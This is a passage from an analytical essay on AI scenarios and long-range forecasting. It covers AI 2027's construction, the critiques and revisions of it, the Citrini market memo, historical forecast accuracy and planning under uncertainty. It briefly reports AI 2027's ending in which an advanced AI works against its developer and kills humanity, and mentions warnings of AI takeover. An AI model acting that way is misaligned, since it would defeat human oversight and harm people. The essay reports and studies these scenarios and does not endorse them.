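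Subtracting the table's middle column from its last gives a rough estimate of the effect of the ready-made stories. They seem to have made the risks feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations but changed policy attitudes by only −0.06 and 0.13. Almost every published AI scenario is a ready-made story, so this comparison may be more relevant to scenario writers than the headline results.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that attitudes to science funding changed less than attitudes to satellite security because people had already made up their minds about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and people who knew less about it changed more. The gap may also be partly due to the questions. One of the two questions about science funding asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, which a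 story about a future appointment could hardly change. The satellite questions asked about spending and voting. In both experiments, participants answered immediately after writing, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

Some participants also rejected the vivid details. The 14-month wait made the story feel real to some but seemed absurd to others. The most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet the satellite story changed attitudes more. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy.

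### How *AI 2027* was built

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. The team wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games, expert comments and the experience of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 essay predicting the years to 2026 later read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history.

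In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 while working much faster and at lower cost. AI systems then take over research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced system is working against it. In one, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it keeps racing, and AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

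Kokotajlo and colleagues called AI 2027 their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. That makes it partly a forecast, but they considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ by several years. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next three years 15%, and spreads the rest over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 65% chance that the event comes after 2028. They added a note explaining this to the scenario's web page in November 2025, after the title had given readers a simpler impression for seven months.

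In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained why the scenario is so specific. He said a vague account is more likely to be true, but a specific one can be worth having even if it is unlikely, because it gives people a definite hypothesis to examine. Critics soon did examine the model behind the scenario's dates.

### The dispute over the model

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist. Part of the forecast depended on AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model gave a large weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

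Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The next takes 4.5 months, the one after that about four, and all the doublings together take

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 50 months, however short it is at the start. If AI can do 15-minute tasks today, it will reach tasks of a working month in about 31 months. If it can do only 15-second tasks, it will get there in about 40. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter thus delays the result by less than nine months, whereas with steady doublings the delay would be about 30 months. The critic argued that neither theory nor past data gave much support for such a curve, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not match their own model.

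The authors acknowledged several errors, including the one in the graph, but continued to expect acceleration. They argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks. This is plausible, but it does not establish how much faster each doubling should be, and the date depends heavily on that figure. Their replacement model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

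In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead came close to the critic's position in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They preferred to forecast from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would require an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, so full automation would arrive 21 months later, in May 2028.

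This model is easier to argue with because each input has an obvious meaning, but its result is still sensitive to those inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027. A third method, based on company revenue, gave a similar answer, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for greater confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and he and his co-authors admitted that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

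### How the predictions have held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared the scenario with what had happened by early 2026. Overall, measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes place within 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

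The average combined very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, rather than the two the scenario predicted. On a standard test of fixing software bugs, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%.

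The figure for uplift shows how much such grades depend on the method. In a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, one of the authors attributed uplift's 17% pace mainly to their having lowered their estimate of where it started. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.10 to 1.30, then later decided that the true starting point was 1.00 and the present level was 1.13. Uplift would have covered 15% of the predicted 0.20 rise if measured from the original starting point, but 65% if measured from the corrected one.

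Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. It described AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but made absurd mistakes in use, and coding agents that were already changing programmers' work. Some of this was easy to predict, as the authors said of a long passage on how companies train their models. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was two months at most.

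By August 2026 they put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026, and that the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

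The assessment changed again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

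"Five months ahead" and "70 to 90% of the pace" conflict less than they seem to, because the first uses a single measure and the second averages many. That single measure matters most for whether research will keep accelerating, but it is among the hardest to estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, in line with METR's tentative guess, the speed-up from AI alone could be anywhere from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 2.4.

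### Dates that moved out and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published new dates repeatedly since the scenario appeared.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI as good as the best programmers, but faster and cheaper | Somewhat later than 2027 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
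| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder achievement than the rows above it, so the latest revision is larger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo had given AI an even chance of replacing all researchers before 2029. The forecasts from August onwards also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project had promised revisions in both directions.

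These authors were right to revise their forecasts publicly when they got new evidence. But if three months of evidence can move the forecast date of such an event by a year or more, planners should not treat any of the dates as precise. In August, Lifland's median date for automated coding was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

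People who disagreed with the authors have also changed their views. FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the original models, had expected progress to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The authors moved towards that view during 2025, then moved back in early 2026. One FutureSearch forecaster who had found the scenario far-fetched wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

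If November's forecast proves right, the scenario will have been more accurate than the revisions its authors made in late 2025. That would not necessarily show that the model was sound, since a badly built model can also give the right year. As of December 2026, the scenario's most important predictions are for dates still to come.

### From readers to decisions

The scenario quickly reached people with power. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. In one of the scenario's endings, the race with China leads to disaster, but a reader can accept the story and still conclude that the US must win the race.

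Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, which he founded. The original scenario made no recommendations, but by then the group had published a plan for governments, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario gave its authors an audience, but it is hard to trace any particular law or company decision to it because companies and governments were also responding to new models and security incidents over the same months.

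### A memo from 2028 and a fall in the market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment analysis, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by its founder James van Geelen and the investor Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028, in which American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. They labelled it a scenario, not a prediction.

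In the memo, the crisis happens because AI works well. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend some of the savings on more AI. The workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs in the same way. AI agents that shop for the lowest price remove the fees that delivery apps and card networks depend on. Software companies then default on their loans, and well-paid professionals start to miss mortgage payments. Output keeps growing in the national accounts, but the income from it does not reach the people who used to spend it.

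The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. American Express and DoorDash, both named in the memo, each fell about 7%. IBM fell 13%, but Anthropic had announced that day that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use.

Trade policy may also explain the wider fall. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a new global tariff of 10% the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday, so Monday was also investors' first chance to react to the increase. The losses in companies the memo named are better evidence of its influence than the fall in the index, since a general tariff gives investors little reason to sell shares in a food-delivery company in particular. But investors had already been selling software shares for weeks over fears about AI.

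Even if the memo caused the whole fall in the index, it need only have made investors, on average, think its scenario slightly more likely. If shares would be worth 38% less in that scenario than otherwise, raising its probability by 2.6 percentage points would lower share prices by about 1% (0.38 × 2.6%). The index recovered most of the loss on Tuesday.

Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms, replied within days. Its strategist Frank Flight pointed out that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, and that surveys showed no sudden jump in daily use of AI at work. He expected adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly and levelling off. He also argued that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power, and that companies would stop replacing people once machines cost more than workers. In his view, the memo's spiral would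 require AI to replace nearly all labour while governments did nothing and the owners of AI neither spent nor invested enough of their gains to keep demand up.

The last point is the strongest, because somebody receives the income from everything an economy produces. The memo's scenario requires that income to go to people who leave much of it unspent, and governments and central banks to respond too slowly. The job advertisements are weaker evidence, because they cover early 2026, before the memo's worst losses, and vacancies can rise from a low level and still be scarce. Flight gave good reasons to think the full sequence unlikely, but he did not rule out a smaller version in which office workers lose income faster than other spending replaces it.

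### Who acts on a scenario, and does accuracy matter?

Both stories reached large audiences, but only the memo had readers who could act on it within a day. An investor who owned DoorDash shares could read why the company might fail and sell on Monday morning, whereas a nurse in Menon and Zhang's experiment who became worried about automation could do little except answer a survey differently. A scenario's effect may therefore depend on its readers' power to act. This is a guess from two cases, since no experiment has compared the same scenario across audiences with different power to act, but it fits how little attitudes to policy changed in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

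When a story appears may also matter more than the date it predicts. The memo arrived when investors were already nervous about software companies. In November 2026, forecasters who had read AI scenarios for years sharply changed their predicted dates after METR published a measurement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several such changes, including Paul Christiano's warning that AI might take over within six to twelve months, but also reports many sceptics. The measurement prompted these changes, though a scenario may help people see why such a number is important.

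Some campaigners, by contrast, recommend stories of harms that people can connect to their own lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this recommendation after testing messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, while those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers acknowledge that a vivid case, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but they consider these stories useful however common the harm is. They want to create demand for regulation, and a message can do that without giving people an accurate idea of the risk.

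Neither scenario could have gained its initial influence through proven accuracy. Vance read *AI 2027* within weeks of its release, before anyone could test most of it, and investors had one night to consider a memo about the next two years. Readers could judge the authors' records and whether the steps made sense, but not whether the events would happen. Famous scenarios are also a biased sample, because equally careful ones that nobody read don't appear in accounts like this.

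A scenario can become less accurate because it influences people. If readers of *AI 2027* persuade governments to slow development, its racing ending will not happen, and anyone who simply compares the scenario with events would count that as an error. The *AI 2027* team now forecasts what happens if nobody intervenes, but this avoids the problem only until somebody does. After that, nobody can observe the future they forecast.

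## How accurate are forecasts that look decades ahead?

The most important dates in *AI 2027* are still to come, but the dates in many older long-range forecasts have passed, so researchers can check how well people predicted events 10, 25 or 50 years ahead. Some forecasters did clearly better than guessing. They did best on things that change slowly and on trends that happened to last, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can predict an abrupt break.

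### How scoring works

Researchers usually score forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that the port will double its traffic by 2060 scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

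Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the chance really is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who claims certainty can expect a worse score of 0.30. A lucky guess can beat good judgement on a single question, so researchers average scores over many questions.

Nobody has yet scored a set of century-scale forecasts this way. People in 1926 seldom attached probabilities to their predictions, and today's forecasts for 2126 have a hundred years to run. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that even on shorter timescales, a well-designed experiment takes at least ten years to give a result. Researchers therefore mostly score old predictions, many of which are too vague to score well or badly. The nuclear-waste panel's probabilities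 are precise enough, but they cover the next 10,000 years, so nobody alive today will see the outcome.

Probability forecasts are also hard to check because history happens only once. If the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of getting through all 25 years without one. So we can't tell from the absence of a war whether the true risk was 5% a year or almost nothing.

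### A 25-year test

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest test with proper probabilities. Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were specialists in nuclear weapons or border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders and secession. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

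The table shows average Brier scores. The "actual rate" rows show what a forecaster would have scored by giving every case the true frequency of change as its probability, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: actual rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
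| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over generalists. One explanation that Tetlock and colleagues consider is that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why states break up.

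The specialists spent only about a minute on each country, which makes their success more impressive. But that success depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although most countries appear six times, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

Many forecasters also failed to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Forecasters who put the five-year chance at 10% or more mostly gave 25-year estimates below the result of this formula, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it.

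Tetlock and colleagues extended the scores beyond 25 years by fitting a curve. On that curve, soon after year 50, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to every question, while the nuclear specialists do better than that for a century. Answering 50% is a low standard for rare events. Someone who had predicted no change anywhere would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders after 25 years.

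### Grading old visions of the future

Predictions about technology go back further but are harder to score. Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". They judged about 45% to be accurate. They rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly and gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

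Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, because they described a separate list of even-money bets as less likely. If they gave each innovation a 92% chance and 45% of them happened, their average Brier score would be

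0.45 × 0.08² + 0.55 × 0.92² ≈ 0.47.

The forecasters' Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their list contained useful ideas, but anyone who had planned around their stated confidence would have done badly.

Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, a much higher share than for the whole list. The economist John Kay explains why in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener could not have known in 1967 which trend would last.

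Science-fiction writers make a useful comparison because they are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a study that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb Research, which searched 475 nonfiction books, essays and interviews by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions. The table covers those that looked at least 30 years ahead.

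| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, without the unclear ones | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that such a record is good enough to take today's forecasts of transformative AI seriously, since they involve far more work. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing them, but the accuracy percentages can't show how much weight the forecasts deserve. Arb's graders had to guess how surprising each prediction had been at the time, and some of Heinlein's correct ones were as safe as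 saying that nobody would travel through time. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average.

A futurist's accuracy score can depend more on who grades the predictions than on who made them. Kurzweil has claimed that 127 of his 147 predictions, or 86%, were correct. Outside volunteers who graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 found no more than 50% correct, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked a list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% and found 7% accurate. These graders didn't all assess the same predictions, so strictness explains only part of the gap. Nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 show the effect of strictness more clearly. Luu gives him 4.5 out of nine for what he wrote, but seven or eight if predictions get credit for being right about the general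 direction.

Luu's better forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, whereas the weaker ones applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Luu picked the successful ones from memory, so this pattern is plausible but untested. Mullins, in a larger review of old forecasts, found that analysing trends worked better than asking experts, and that economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no worse than those for ten. Tetlock's forecasters did become less accurate the further ahead they looked, but he asked them the same questions for each period. Forecasters in a historical collection choose what to predict, and may save their safest claims for the distant future.

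### What forecasters expected from AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Participants argued from June to October and could win prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

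How a question is asked can affect a forecast more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. A staff member said in reply to a comment that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected. Nobody had tested whether they were. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks.

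By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The next table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
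| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad question is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. All four misses were bad, but they weren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. The forecasters overestimated carbon removal, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to be removing 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the true figure was about 10,000.

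Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than the trend.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. So far it can't, because the people who did best on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

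Extending a trend has also worked for predicting AI's own ability to forecast. In 2025 the best language model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they probably have. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, partly because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would do now. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

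### Two questions, 69 years apart

The largest survey of AI researchers has the same problem with wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and they published the results in a journal in 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe it as the most recent large survey of experts as of early 2026. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach an even chance of full automation of labour until 2116.

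Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the decades an economy may take to adopt what machines can do, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, so slow adoption is not a good explanation. Grace and colleagues defined full automation of labour as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together.

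The questions also differed in other ways. Before answering the question about labour, people had to estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a difficult case probably led them to give a later date for the automation of all jobs. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Different people answered the two questions, so hardly anyone had a chance to notice the inconsistency.

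Smaller changes in wording matter too. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance, while others gave the chance for a fixed year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift the result by 10 to 15 years. The date for every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, a shift of about the same size. The date for all labour had moved by 48 years.

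The early part of each forecast varies much less. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that all labour could be automated by 2037, only ten years later. Planners get a more consistent answer from this survey about whether to prepare for an early surprise than about the most likely date.

The survey's respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a website that handles payments from scratch by 2028, and as of 2026 coding agents can already do that. AI does not yet outperform people at everything, as Hong's tests on office tasks showed. But respondents gave it only a 10% chance of doing so by 2027, so this neither supports nor undermines the 2047 date. They also answered before the first reasoning models came out in 2024.

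Newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, and that some forecasts on Metaculus have moved from about 50 years away to about five. They regard the agreement between methods as a real signal. It is some evidence, but the estimates aren't independent, because the forecasters all watched the same AI models improve and read each other's work.

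### Why breaks are hard to forecast

Extending a trend usually gives a forecast that is hard to improve on, because most trends continue in most years. The method assumes that the trend will continue, so it misses every break in it, and the usual way of scoring forecasts barely penalises these misses.

Suppose a technological break happens once in a hundred years. One forecaster gives it a 0% chance every year, and another gives it the correct 1%. Over the century, the first has an average Brier score of 0.0100 and the second 0.0099 (lower is better). Until the break happens, though, the forecaster who ruled it out has a perfect score, and the one who gave the correct probability has a slightly worse one.

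Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different measure for such events, the logarithmic score. If f is the forecast probability, the score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The forecaster who gave the break a 1% chance each year scores 4.6 in the year it comes, while the one who said 0% gets an infinitely bad score. This discourages people from ruling anything out, but no scoring rule can identify the better forecaster before the event, and after an extinction nobody would be left to apply one.

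In the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, whether a single event happened determined which group scored better. Nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and 11% within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the same forecasts would have given them the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. For the century to 2097, both groups put the risk at about 40%.

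People who expect a technological break tend to name dates that pass without one. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Good expected a machine cleverer than people by 2000, and Vinge expected one by 2023. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so in 15 years his predicted date had moved 18 years later.

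This record looks damning partly because of when people check it. Suppose a technological break will come in 2050, and a hundred forecasters have named dates spread evenly over the century from 2000. By the end of 2026, about 27 of those dates will have passed, all of them too early. Yet the group as a whole is unbiased, because half its dates are too early and half are too late. Mullins found that long-term forecasts of all kinds missed early about as often as they missed late. A forecaster who keeps postponing the same prediction, as Kurzweil did, deserves less trust, but the failure of other people's early dates is a much weaker reason to reject a new one.

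We don't yet know whether AI experts are any better at this than other people. A 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala seemed to show that they weren't, since both groups' predictions looked the same. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction shows only that the groups predict differently, and nobody can tell which is closer until the predicted event happens.

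### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast about society, unlike a weather forecast, can alter what it predicts. This is called reflexivity. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point of risk in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the real risk by 0.6 points. A forecast of 40% would then be too high, because it would lower the risk to 16%. The accurate forecast would be 25%, since the precautions it prompts would lower the risk by 15 points, from 40% to 25%.

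In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, as long as their reactions change smoothly with the published figure. Governments often don't react smoothly. Suppose a risk is 40% if the government does nothing, and the government acts to cut it to 10% only when the published figure is 30% or more. No public forecast can then be right, because any figure below 30% leaves the risk at 40%, and any figure of 30% or more reduces it to 10%.

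Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Luu recalls that the semiconductor industry used to publish a roadmap of how fast chips should improve, and that companies raced to beat it. For a time chips improved faster than Moore's law. Kurzweil took the figures as support for a general law of accelerating progress, but engineers who knew about the race expected the burst to end.

AI forecasts could make the outcomes they predict more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues note that models of AI progress increasingly influence investment, and money raised on the promise that advanced AI will arrive early pays for computers that make early arrival more likely. A forecast of disaster might slow development or, if companies fear a less careful rival, speed it up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

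Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how forecast dates would change under different policies or levels of investment. This is more useful to a government than a single date because it shows what a decision might achieve, but it is harder to score because only one of the policies will happen. When many cities face the same choice, researchers can compare those that act with those that don't. They can't test forecasts about transformative AI this way, because there is only one world economy.

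## How can one plan across futures whose odds are disputed?

Forecasts of transformative AI differ by decades, and forecasters have mostly failed to persuade each other. A council that needs a port can't wait for them to agree. It can use rough odds while allowing for the chance that those odds are wrong, or look for a plan that does reasonably well whichever future occurs.

### Dividing effort by rough odds

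Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget for research on several futures, only one of which will happen. In *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg models this choice. Future i has probability p_i and receives a share a_i of the effort. If that future happens, the work on it is worth √a_i. The square root represents diminishing returns, because early researchers on a topic find the easy results. Four times the effort only doubles the value. The expected value is the sum of p_i × √a_i over all the futures.

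Effort is best divided when moving a little of it from one future to another gains nothing. Extra effort on future i adds p_i / (2√a_i) per unit, so this quantity must be equal for all the futures. √a_i is therefore proportional to p_i, and a_i to p_i². If there are two futures, with chances of 90% and 10%, they get about 99% and 1% of the effort, a ratio of 81 to 1.

| Division of effort | Expected payoff | Payoff if the 90% future happens | Payoff if the 10% future happens |
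|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99–1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 90–10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50–50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A 99–1 division has the highest expected payoff, but choosing 90–10 instead lowers it by only about 2% and triples what the foundation gets if the unlikely future happens.

The right division of effort also depends on how fast returns diminish. If the payoff is the logarithm of effort, the best shares equal the odds, 90% and 10%. Effort should be spread more evenly than the odds only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically. With a payoff of −1/a_i, for example, where a_i is the effort spent on future i, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives 75% and 25%.

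Sandberg's formula treats all futures as equally important. If work on future i is worth v_i times as much, because more is at stake or because that future is easier to influence, p_i × v_i replaces p_i. A future with a 10% chance and nine times the stakes should then get as much effort as one with a 90% chance. With thirty times the stakes, it should get 92% of the budget. Because the formula squares p_i × v_i, it magnifies mistakes in estimating the stakes. A foundation that doubles its guess from nine to eighteen should raise the unlikely future's share from 50% to 80%.

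### Should researchers study neglected futures?

Robin Hanson has argued that researchers crowd onto a few popular scenarios. Critics had asked why he studied brain emulation when other kinds of AI seemed likelier to come first. He replied that perhaps a hundred times as many people worked on those other kinds, which were probably not a hundred times as likely. He added that because research on any one scenario has diminishing returns, attention should be spread across scenarios more evenly than their probabilities are.

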